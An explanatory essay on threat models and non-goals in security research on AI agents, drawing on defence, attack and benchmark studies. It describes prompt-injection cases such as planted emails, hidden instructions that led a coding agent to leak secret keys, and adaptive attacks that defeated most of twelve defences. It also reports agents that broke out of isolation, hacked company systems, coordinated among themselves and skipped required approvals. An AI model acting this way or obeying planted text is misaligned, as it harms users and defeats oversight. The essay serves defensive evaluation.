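# Threat models and non-goals in security papers on AI agents: how to write them and how to review them

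## AI agents, threat models and non-goals: the basic terms

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools such as a search engine, an email account or a payment service. Agents act on text that strangers may have written, and researchers study how to attack them, how to defend them and how to measure the defences. Each result holds for a particular system facing a particular attacker. A threat model is the part of a paper in which the authors describe which system they protect, what they trust, who the attacker is, and what the attacker knows, can do and wants. A non-goal is an attack, harm or property about which the authors deliberately make no claim. The threat model, security goals and non-goals together make up the paper's specification.

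### The agent loop

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, processes each output (for instance by calling a function that the model selected) and feeds the result into the next prompt. For example, a user might ask an email assistant to deal with this week's invoices. The assistant can read the inbox, open the user's files, send messages and make payments. The software sends the model the request and a description of these tools. The model responds with a tool call, such as a request to list recent emails. The software runs the call and adds the text of the emails to the model's input. The model then selects another tool, such as the payment tool, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

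The weak point is where the emails enter the model's input. The model receives the user's request and the emails as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which words carry authority. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Suppose a stranger sends an email containing an instruction to pay a certain account. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, its next tool call is a payment, and the software executes it because the user gave the assistant permission to pay bills. An instruction to send out a confidential file could work the same way. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the attack as a problem of authorization, meaning who may cause which action, and uses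 "content" for the case of a chatbot that only produces a harmful sentence.

OpenAI has demonstrated something similar on its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the browser's agent is a higher-value target because it views pages, clicks and types as the user would. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal test in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent scanned the inbox to draft an out-of-office reply, but sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI said it had trained the latest version against such attacks.

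A rule of thumb from Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection in 2022, applies to the leaked file. A system is open to data theft if it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The email assistant meets all three conditions. Willison adds that his rule covers only data theft, so it does not apply to the fraudulent payment or the resignation letter.

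### Who attacks whom

The attacks above are indirect prompt injections. A third party plants instructions in content, such as an email or a web page, that the agent reads while working for a user, who is usually the victim. The attacker must be able to control that content but doesn't need access to the application.

In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. The developer of the email assistant has given the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the user types text meant to override them. The target is the developer or the company that runs the service. NIST's examples include users who extract the system prompt or manipulate an agent's tool calls to reach the database behind it.

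A jailbreak also comes from the user, but it targets the restrictions on what the model will produce. A user who gets the assistant to write a scam letter it would normally refuse has jailbroken it, and the victim is whoever receives the letter.

Definitions of "prompt injection" vary. In January 2024 Willison complained that an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection, and two months later Willison (2024) wrote a post on the difference. As quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. The 2025 edition of the taxonomy puts jailbreaks and direct prompt injections side by side under "direct prompting attacks", but it also lists jailbreak techniques among the means of indirect injection. If a paper says only "prompt injection", readers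 therefore cannot tell whether the user is the victim or the attacker. This is a serious omission because a defence that trusts whatever the user types may work well against planted emails but do nothing about a malicious user.

### Goals, non-goals, assumptions and limitations

Suppose a team adds a payment check to the email assistant. Ordinary code blocks any payment unless the payee is on a list that the user has approved. In its threat model, the team might assume that the attacker wants money, can send the user any number of emails, and knows how the assistant and the check work, but has no access to the user's account, the model or the server. The team trusts the user and the checking code.

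A security goal is a property that the team promises to maintain against that attacker, here that no payment goes to an unlisted payee. A non-goal is a property that the team does not promise to maintain, here that the assistant's summaries are true. A stranger may still get the assistant to report that an invoice is overdue when it is not. An assumption is a condition that must hold for the claim to apply, such as that outsiders cannot edit the list of payees. A limitation is a known weakness in the claim or in the evidence for it, such as tests that used only one model and forty hand-written emails.

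Non-goals, assumptions and limitations are easy to mix up, but they affect the promise about payments differently. The promise depends on the assumption that outsiders can't get at the list, so it no longer applies if one does. Preventing false summaries is a non-goal, so an outsider who causes one hasn't broken the promise, which never covered summaries. The use of only forty emails is a limitation. If that was too few, the promise may be false and nobody has found out yet.

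### The general form of a security claim

Most claims about the security of an agent fit one form: for every attacker in class A acting on system S, while the trust assumptions T hold, property P holds; the authors claim nothing about the exclusions N. In symbols, with a standing for a single attacker:

∀a ∈ A: T ⇒ P(S, a)

The threat model supplies S, A and T, the security goals supply P, and the non-goals supply N. The table fills in the letters for the payment check and for *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and other institutions. The paper proposes enforcing security outside the model with a reference monitor, a component that permits or refuses each action according to a policy. The monitor belongs to what the paper calls the trusted computing base, the components whose compromise would void the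 claim.

| Letter | Payment check | Position paper |
|---|---|---|
| S, the system | The email assistant with its model, its tools and the check | An agent and the interfaces through which it reaches files, commands, networks and stored data |
| A, the attackers | Anyone who can send the user email | Anyone who controls web pages, documents, code repositories or tool outputs that the agent reads |
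| T, the trust assumptions | The checking code works; outsiders cannot edit the list | The operating system, the isolation, the policy and the monitor work correctly; no security-relevant action bypasses the monitor |
| P, the property | No payment to an unlisted payee | No action or flow of information that the policy prohibits |
| N, the exclusions | False summaries | Ridding models of sycophancy, hallucination or deception; existential risk |

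A claim grows stronger as A gets larger and T gets weaker, and the easiest way for an author to undermine a claim is to assume too much in T. If the team assumed that the model never obeys instructions in an email, its claim would be true but worthless, because the assumption contains the conclusion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by contrast, assumes nothing about how the model behaves and even counts it as a possible attacker of the trusted components. A recent incident supports this choice. During internal evaluations, OpenAI's own agents broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

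P needs the same care. The position paper's property concerns what the policy prohibits, and the paper concedes that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what the user meant. The payment check has the same gap, since a user may have approved a payee by mistake. In many papers P is a limit on a rate, such as "attacks succeed in at most 2% of cases", and the paper then has to define what counts as a case.

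N does not appear in the formula, which covers only A and P whether or not anyone writes an exclusion down. The written list shows readers that the false summaries were noticed and left out on purpose.

### Defence papers, attack papers and benchmark papers

A defence paper makes the claim in its full form, about every attacker in A, including attackers with ideas that nobody has had yet, but its experiments can try only some of them. Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against explicit privilege rules, illustrates this gap. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of injections from 39.9% to 1.0% on the benchmark introduced in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent on the same benchmark with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured a fall from 25.8% to 4.2%, averaged over three runs. The model is part of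 S, so these figures describe two different systems and neither pair corrects the other.

Narisetty and colleagues also hand-wrote an adaptive attack, designed with the defence in mind, and it succeeded in 2.6% of cases, no better than the ordinary attacks. They wrote that this result is consistent with the hypothesis that enforcement outside the model is a harder target for adaptive attackers, but does not establish it, because they had tested one weak model with one attack template and had not tried stronger, optimized attacks. To extend this result to "every attacker in A", an author needs an argument from the design of the defence, which the experiments then test.

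An attack paper needs only one success, because its claim is the negation of the defence claim, ∃a ∈ A: T ∧ ¬P(S, a), which means that some attacker in the class breaks the property while the assumptions hold. One case in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside a network lookup, using a command that the product allowed to run without the user's approval. One such demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but measuring how often it works takes repeated trials.

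An attack refutes a defence only if it stays within that defence's terms. An attacker who starts by editing the list of payees is outside T, so the attack does not refute the claim about the payment check. A prospective customer might still reasonably decide that a check whose list can be edited this way is not worth buying.

Benchmark papers provide a way to measure attacks and defences, and the results depend on what a researcher tests with it. Debenedetti and colleagues built simulated environments for office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. In the banking environment, a user task might be to pay a bill stored in a text file, and an attacker's goal might be to move money to the attacker's account. They paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which turned 97 user tasks into 629 security cases. After each run, fixed code checks the state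 of the environment to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. They avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge.

Debenedetti and colleagues report that attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% once a detector screened for injections. Those figures apply to the models and attacks of 2024. The framework can take new attacks and defences because they considered a fixed list of attacks unsatisfactory for judging robustness. A low attack success rate shows only that the chosen attacks failed on these tasks. Anyone who concludes more about a defence has to supply the reasons.

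### Kerckhoffs, Saltzer and Schroeder

Cryptographers were stating what the enemy knows before computers existed. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, requires that a cipher system stay secure even if it falls into enemy hands, as long as the key is secret. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Designers who follow the principle can still keep their designs secret, but they have to assume that the enemy has a copy.

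Narisetty and colleagues apply the principle to agents. Their attacker knows the whole design, including any defence in place, but does not control the model's weights or the enforcement layer. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that side information about the system or the victim helped injection attacks only marginally. A threat model should still assume an informed attacker, because a claim about every attacker in A also covers those who learn to use the information better.

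*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) brought the idea into computer security and set out eight design principles. Its central pages are reprinted in *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), a set of university course materials. They give an early explanation of why claims about "every attacker" are so hard to support. Preventing all unauthorized actions is a negative requirement, and penetration exercises against a number of general-purpose systems had all ended with users obtaining information they had no right to. Open design applies Kerckhoffs's principle to computers. Economy of mechanism means keeping protection code small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line, which makes the assumptions in T easier to believe. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Least privilege gives each program only the rights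 its job requires, which limits the damage when an assumption turns out to be false.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder noted that not everyone used to military security accepted open design, since a secret design might make attacks harder and more likely to be detected. Authors who publish their defence give up any such advantage. Of the other principles, Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of the field while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". The 2026 position paper assumes that its monitor provides complete mediation, so an author who puts this into T is assuming something that has been hard to maintain in practice.

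## Why results are hard to interpret when the threat model is missing

Suppose the developers of the payment check report that attacks on the email assistant succeeded 2% of the time. That figure depends on who attacked, what they knew, how many tries they had and which model ran the assistant. If the paper leaves these details out, readers will imagine their own attacker, who may be much stronger than the one the developers tested against.

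### What a success rate depends on

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability of success under a particular threat model. They define that model by what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions attackers work under, including their resources and information. Researchers must also decide how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single result. Two rates are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and each experiment measures its probability accurately.

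The examples from Chouldechova and colleagues are jailbreaks of chat models, but the same arithmetic applies to agents. One study reported that its new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The researchers generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and judged the most promising one, but generated only one response with the older method. If a single try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98, so the number of tries alone could produce a gap of that size. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to the model Llama 2 7B, fifty times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, though the two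 teams used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable.

The number of queries an attacker gets matters for agents too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% with the full budget. A paper could truthfully report either a 13% or a 34% attack success rate in its abstract for the same attacker and model.

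The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded adds its own error. If α is the true probability of success, the expected result is

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally vulnerable (α = 0.5) and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other.

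### An invented comparison

Defence A has a reported attack success rate of 1% against a static attack set, a fixed list that nobody changed in response to the defence. Defence B has a reported rate of 20% against an adaptive attacker, who knew how B works and kept rewriting his attacks to defeat it.

To rank A and B, a reader needs to see both defences face the same attacker. That takes four figures, and the developers have published two. Assume, generously, that both teams used the same model, tasks and scoring, and that an adaptive attacker also tries everything on the static list, so he never does worse than the list. A's adaptive rate could then be anything from 1% to 100%, and B's static rate anything from 0% to 20%. Here are two ways to fill the gaps:

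| | A, static | A, adaptive | B, static | B, adaptive | Better defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1 | 1% | 95% | 0% | 20% | B, against both attackers |
| Possibility 2 | 1% | 8% | 5% | 20% | A, against both attackers |

Both rows are consistent with everything the developers published. More trials of the same kind would make the 1% and the 20% more precise but wouldn't help anyone choose between the rows. A customer who buys A because its figure is lower may be rewarding the team that tested less hard.

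### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

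They used four kinds of attack. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to find wording changes that make the desired output more likely. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for texts that come closer to the goal. In the search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising texts from a pool. The human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. All four repeat a cycle of proposing a text, scoring it and keeping the best. For each defence, the team ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work.

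The table gives the highest automated result that the main text reports for each defence. AgentDojo is the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues.

| Defence | How it works | Test | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with delimiters | AgentDojo | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | AgentDojo | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | Harmful requests | 98% |
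| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Harmful requests | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Forcing a set phrase | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | AgentDojo | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | AgentDojo | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | AgentDojo | 71% |
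| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Swapping one classification task for another | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares tool calls | AgentDojo | 95% |

The defences Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are the closest real match to the invented comparison. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% with AgentDojo's static attack, but above 95% against both defences with the search attack.

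The appendix shows how much these figures depend on the model. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. Even without Spotlighting, the static attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the static attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even without a defence, so a developer who tested only on that model could have reported a perfect score for a defence that did nothing.

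GPT-5 Mini is also the exception to "above 95%". On that model, the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 69% against Prompt Sandwiching and 47% against Spotlighting. The authors write that prompting defences bring no improvement in robustness, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 75% to 47%. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they didn't test this. They also report that results vary a lot between runs, yet they ran each scenario only once.

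Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are "not necessarily comparable across defenses", because they followed each original paper's own test where they could. For example, PIGuard's 71% refers to hijacked tool calls, while RPO's 98% refers to harmful answers. The AgentDojo results are more comparable, but the team still had to drop some attacker goals for Protect AI, because its detector mistook the secret the attacker wanted for an attack and removed it.

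The human contest produced two very different success rates from the same entries. Counted by submission, success on the defended challenges ranged from 0.0% to 43.7%. Counted by scenario, with all participants treated as a single attacker, it was 100% in the 29 scenarios also used to test the search attack, which succeeded in 69%. The rate per submission can even make a defence look harmful. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. But this rate partly reflects the contest rules, because shorter attacks earned more points and people who had already won kept submitting new versions. It also reflects the participants' skills, which varied widely.

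### Whether the attacks stayed inside the declared threat models

Whether these attacks refute each of the 12 defences depends on the threat model its developers set. The study's appendices describe what the attackers knew and saw, which shows where disputes could arise. But the study doesn't compare these details with the threat model in each defence's original paper, so a final verdict on any defence also requires reading that paper.

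Results are hard to interpret when a paper doesn't state what the attacker knows about the defence. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defence paper. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this, so defenders who want to assume an ignorant attacker have to say so. According to Nasr and colleagues, MELON implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing a hidden prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of MELON and in 95% with full knowledge. Even if MELON's threat model had excluded informed attackers, that would not explain the 76% success rate.

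It is harder to judge whether an attacker should get feedback from the detector. When the team attacked the detectors, they gave the attacker each detector's verdict and confidence score. A stranger who sends the user an email normally sees neither. Attackers can get the same information by running their own copy of a published detector, but Model Armor is proprietary, so they would need some way to query it. In the attack on Data Sentinel, the score depended partly on how likely the detector's model was to repeat the secret key. Only an attacker with a copy of that model could practise with an invented key. Whether this attack was fair depends on what the Data Sentinel paper assumed about access.

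The search attacker could also make up to 800 queries and tune a text to one user task at a time. Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro would still be vulnerable to an attacker with far fewer queries, since half of the successful searches needed 14 or fewer. An operator who objects that nobody gets 800 tries at a real inbox has a more plausible case for MELON on GPT-5 Mini, where the median was 110.

The human participants knew less, since they weren't told that a defence might be present and the organizers hid the names of the models. They still produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, which the sender of an email usually can't do.

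### Refuting a claim and showing that it was narrow

MetaSecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate on the static AgentDojo attacks, and Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with their own attacks. The 2% may still be a correct measurement. If the paper claimed only that those particular attacks fail, the claim still holds, but it covered much less than readers may have supposed. If it claimed that the model resists anyone who can plant text in a tool result, one successful attacker of that kind refutes it.

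When a paper names no attacker, readers can't tell whether a later attack breaks the defense's claim or falls outside it. The defenders can say afterwards that they never meant to cover attackers with 800 tries, while the attackers can claim to have broken a guarantee that nobody gave. A sentence or two describing the attacker in the original paper would have settled this before anyone ran an attack.

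Nasr and colleagues say that a defence can't count as robust if any adaptive attack of their general type defeats it. They give the attacker ample computing power so that limited resources don't make the defence look stronger than it is. Their standard is right for a claim about every attacker. Weaker claims can still be worth making, and the authors concede that detectors can usefully block unsophisticated attacks. A developer can honestly claim that much if the paper says that it claims nothing more.

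Attack results get overstated too. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, says the study showed attack success above 90% against twelve defences. The study claims this for most of the twelve, and PIGuard is one exception. The paper also attributes the failures to attackers with access to the model's gradients or the detector's decision boundary, but the contest's participants had no gradients and didn't know whether there was a detector.

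The study also left out "plan-then-execute" designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues skipped them because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and added that such designs suit only some tasks. The study is therefore not evidence that these defences fail. Narisetty and colleagues have proposed testing CaMeL and similar defences with strong, optimized attacks. They argue that a near-zero attack success rate would be evidence that these defences really are stronger, and that if the defences collapsed, the field would have repeated its earlier mistake. In June 2026 they wrote that the outcome was not yet known.

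### Other errors that follow from the omission

Readers often apply a result to a different agent from the one tested. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, ran the same 16 types of attack on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on one version and 16.11% on the other, so a success rate reported only for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could be off by more than a factor of three for a reader using the other version. Compressing a model to save memory can matter even more. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 19% of the time on the full version of CodeLlama 7B and 58% to 70% of the time on compressed versions.

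Results also depend on the tasks the agent is given. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences on tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads, for example by choosing its next step according to the contents of a file. Progent and MELON almost entirely stopped attacks that made the agent call the wrong tool, but did little against attacks that changed the details of a permitted call or gave the agent false facts to reason from. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer than 30% of its tasks when there was no attack. A low attack success rate on simple tasks is therefore poor evidence of how a defence will perform on an assistant whose user tells it to follow the instructions in a document.

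Some attack papers assume access that already lets the attacker reach the goal. For example, a paper might have the attacker install a malicious tool on the user's computer, with permission to read every file, and then trick the assistant into sending those files out, even though the tool could have sent them itself. Reviewers can check for this by asking whether the attacker could still succeed without the agent. Assuming strong access isn't always a mistake. Wang and colleagues found that 9 of 37 attack papers assumed access to the model's internals, but reading the weights of a published model doesn't let anyone send email from a stranger's account. Reviewers can't run this check if a paper doesn't list the attacker's access.

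Replications can also test a different claim from the original. Two papers that report results "on AgentDojo" may have used different sets of cases. Nasr and colleagues used 80 of the benchmark's 629 cases and left out the banking tasks, which they considered less realistic. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports static results on 560 cases and adaptive results on 40, and those 40 lean towards tasks that were already vulnerable. The paper discloses this, but the choice of cases may still account for part of any gap between its static and adaptive rates. A failed replication on a different set of cases may be weak evidence against the original claim.

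Missing code makes the problem worse. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that its attacks were hard to compare with earlier adaptive ones because there were too few reproducible implementations. The paper instead used AgentDojo scenarios and a variant of its own attacker, which found working injections in 6 of 80 cases with 25 queries. Comparing that 7.5% with the 69% from the 800-query search would repeat the mistake of ranking A and B.

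### How often papers leave out the threat model

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often papers on agents omit a threat model or non-goals. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers 41 defences against prompt injection and 37 attack papers, all collected by October 2025. For each defence, it records where the defence intervenes, the overhead it adds and which security properties it protects, but not whether the paper states a threat model or lists exclusions.

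Its figures do show why such a count would be useful. All 41 defences protect integrity, meaning outsiders can't change what the agent does. Seventeen also protect confidentiality, and none protects availability, so none is designed to stop an attacker from trapping an agent in an endless loop. The survey's categories don't show whether a defence's authors left availability out on purpose, which would make it a non-goal, or never thought of it.

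All five benchmarks in the survey come with attacks written from templates, while 14 of the 37 attack papers use automated optimization. This suggests that a team that runs a standard benchmark as supplied, without choosing an attacker, is in effect testing against one who doesn't adapt to the defence, whether or not the paper mentions it.

Other reviews describe related problems but don't give that number. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and found that results are hard to compare because studies use different metrics and rarely include adaptive testing. They examined 22 experimental studies in detail, but included only those that described the attacker well enough to classify, which excluded the papers with the least clear descriptions. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems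 Security*, reviewed 100 papers and call evaluation methods "often incomparable", but their review covers agents that do security work, not agents under attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found definitions of attack success "frequently ambiguous" in the jailbreak literature but gave no figure.

The closest thing to a count of missing threat models comes from Evertz and colleagues, who checked 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 for nine common flaws. In 73.6% of the papers, readers couldn't identify the exact model, and none of those papers discussed the problem. In 47.2%, findings were extended to other models without enough evidence. These figures cover only one part of a threat model, the system under test, and many of the papers are about using language models to find software bugs, not about agents. The method would still work well for counting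 threat models. Two reviewers read each paper independently, resolved their disagreements, and could mark a point as "unclear from text". That label might be the most common one in a count of threat models.

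## Describing the system, its assets and the parts that are trusted

An author can settle S and T, the system and the trust assumptions, before thinking about attacks. It helps to work in a fixed order: name the people and organizations involved, list what could be harmed, list the tools and what each may do, label every input channel, name the trusted computing base, and record the exact version tested. An author who starts with the trusted computing base can easily forget parts that don't look like components, such as the list of approved payees.

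### People and assets

The email assistant involves more parties than its user and the strangers who write to him. An employer (the operator) may have set it up for its staff, another company trained the model, a third runs the payment service, and the inbox holds customers' details. A paper should say which of these parties are trusted and who the victim is if the promise fails. For example, if the assistant leaks an invoice, the victim may be a customer who didn't know the assistant existed.

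The most important distinction is whether the operator and the user are the same person. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that checks an agent's tool calls. They name two adversaries, an outsider who controls content the agent reads and the user who gives the agent its task. They note that a hostile user only makes sense where someone else sets the rules, as in a company. This matters for the payment check because its user approves the payees. A dishonest employee could approve himself, and the promise would protect nobody. For the claim to cover employees, the company has to keep the list of payees. AGATE has a setting for this case that applies the operator's permissions and ignores the user's approvals.

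The next list is of assets, the things worth protecting. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists private data, credentials, the machines and cloud budget that the agent can use up, and the integrity of the agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues add the agent's memory and the defence's own settings and records. These are easy to overlook, but they matter because an attacker who can edit the list of payees has little need for another attack.

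The list should also give each asset's location. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent could access AGATE's own files, but they used a default location instead of the deployment's actual one, so they did not test access to the real files.

### Tools and their authority

For each tool, a paper should state what it can reach, whose credentials it uses, which details of a call the model chooses and whether a person has to approve the call. "Can send email" is too vague, because it could mean that the assistant can write to anyone, in the user's name, with any of the user's files attached.

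The list has to include every channel through which data can leave the system, including those not called tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let an attacker receive all of a user's later conversations. The app leaked them by loading an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's data in the image's URL. A list of the functions offered to the model could easily have omitted image loading.

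The amount of authority an agent's tools have can change a result. Zhang and colleagues ran 12 business scenarios, such as refunds and mailbox cleaning, with three different lists of tools permitted by the operator. AGATE's authorization check refused five calls when the list included all 22 tools, five when it included only those each scenario needed, and 11 when it was empty. A refused call isn't necessarily a prevented attack, and the researchers didn't measure how much legitimate work the agent could still do with the empty list. But readers couldn't interpret a count of 11 refusals without knowing which tools were permitted.

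### Labelling the input channels

A channel's label, trusted or untrusted, depends on who could have written its content, however harmless the content looks. Narisetty and colleagues trust the system prompt and, with a caveat, what the user types. They label everything else untrusted, including web pages, files, emails, tool results, saved memory and the output of other agents. Any channel missing from the list should count as untrusted. They point out that FIDES, a defence that tracks where data came from, treats anything left unlabelled as trusted.

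The caveat about the user comes from Willison, who points out that someone can trick a user into pasting hostile text. A paper that trusts the whole prompt can make claims about attacks in content that the agent fetches, but it has to exclude pasted text. If the paper doesn't trust the prompt, its claims can also cover pasted text and even hostile users, but permission has to come from something other than the prompt. The payment check partly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where the request for a payment came from. It blocks a pasted instruction to pay an unlisted account as it would any other, provided that the user approves payees on a screen the model can't operate.

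Tool descriptions, from which the model learns what each tool does, are harder to classify because an agent has to follow them to some extent to work at all. Zhang and colleagues let the model read them but don't accept them as a source of permission, which seems the right compromise. A threat model with this rule can include attackers who write malicious descriptions, at least for actions that the operator's rules prohibit. Treating the descriptions as trusted requires assuming that someone has vetted every tool.

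Whether to trust a tool's provider is a separate question from whether to trust the tool's description. The payment service may pass on a stranger's message, so its results are untrusted even if the company is reliable. But the team must trust the service to pay the account named in the call, because checking the call can't stop the service from sending the money elsewhere. A paper that treats the provider as untrusted can still claim that no call naming an unlisted payee leaves the assistant, but it can't guarantee where the money goes. A log of calls can also miss what happens after a call. In one deployment, Zhang and colleagues observed an effect about 25 seconds after a tool had finished, and their log contained no corresponding event.

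Memory lets an attack outlast the session in which it began. In the ChatGPT flaw, a hostile document planted instructions in the app's saved memories. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a memory file contains a false statement that the user has approved certain refunds indefinitely. With no tools permitted in advance, AGATE refused the refund call because text in memory can't grant permission. A similar forgery concerned the permanent deletion of emails. AGATE refused the agent's call because of where its data came from, but the agent rewrote the details and a later call reached a simulated deletion tool. If a paper treats memory as trusted, its claim covers only agents whose memory nobody has tampered with. Otherwise, the claim can extend to attacks spread over several sessions, and the experiments should include some.

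The output of other agents needs the same caution, because one agent may have read something hostile and passed it on. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present FORGE, a monitor that checks each action against written rules and a record of what influenced it. They tested it on a group of agents that look for links between drugs and health problems. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could query a database of drug labels, and one session's approval didn't carry over to the next. In 15 runs, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries without FORGE and none with it, and they got all 15 answers right either way. If a paper's threat model treats messages between agents as trusted, a guarantee against unauthorized queries holds only as long as every agent follows the rules.

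### Ways of classing the model

The agents in the drug study skipped the approval even though nobody had attacked them, so a threat model also has to cover what an agent might do without an attacker.

Zhang and colleagues treat the model as fallible. It may follow misleading instructions, and they do not trust its statements that an action is safe. Both adversaries in their threat model are people. A paper that describes the model this way can claim protection against outsiders who mislead it, and perhaps against users who misuse it, but makes no claim about a model that looks for ways around the gate on its own initiative.

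Palumbo and colleagues assume that an agent may attempt any action, for any reason. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same assumption, which covers a model that is misaligned or has a hidden backdoor. This allows a much stronger claim, that no prohibited action takes place, whatever its cause and whichever model runs the agent. But every trusted component that the model can reach must then withstand deliberate attack, as an operating system must withstand a hostile program.

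The difference shrinks if the outsider is clever enough to instruct a merely fallible model to attack the gate. It matters most when there is no outsider, as in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, also describes agents coordinating the hack among themselves. A threat model restricted to external attackers would have omitted these agents, who were the only attackers.

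### What belongs in the trusted computing base

Calling a component trusted means that the paper's claim depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. The table compares three trust statements, and the position paper in it is *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

| | Position paper | FORGE | AGATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Untrusted; may attack the trusted components | Untrusted; may attempt any action | Fallible; may follow misleading instructions |
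| Trusted software | Operating system, isolation, monitor, and any machinery that labels data | The code that intercepts actions, the record of influences, and the monitor | The decision code, its adapters and stored records, and the host functions they rely on |
| Where permission comes from | A policy set by a user, administrator or developer | A policy that the authors assume matches the user's intent | The operator's declarations, and approvals that the host software reports |
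| Tools and their results | Generally untrusted | Untrusted if they derive from an untrusted source | Never a source of permission |

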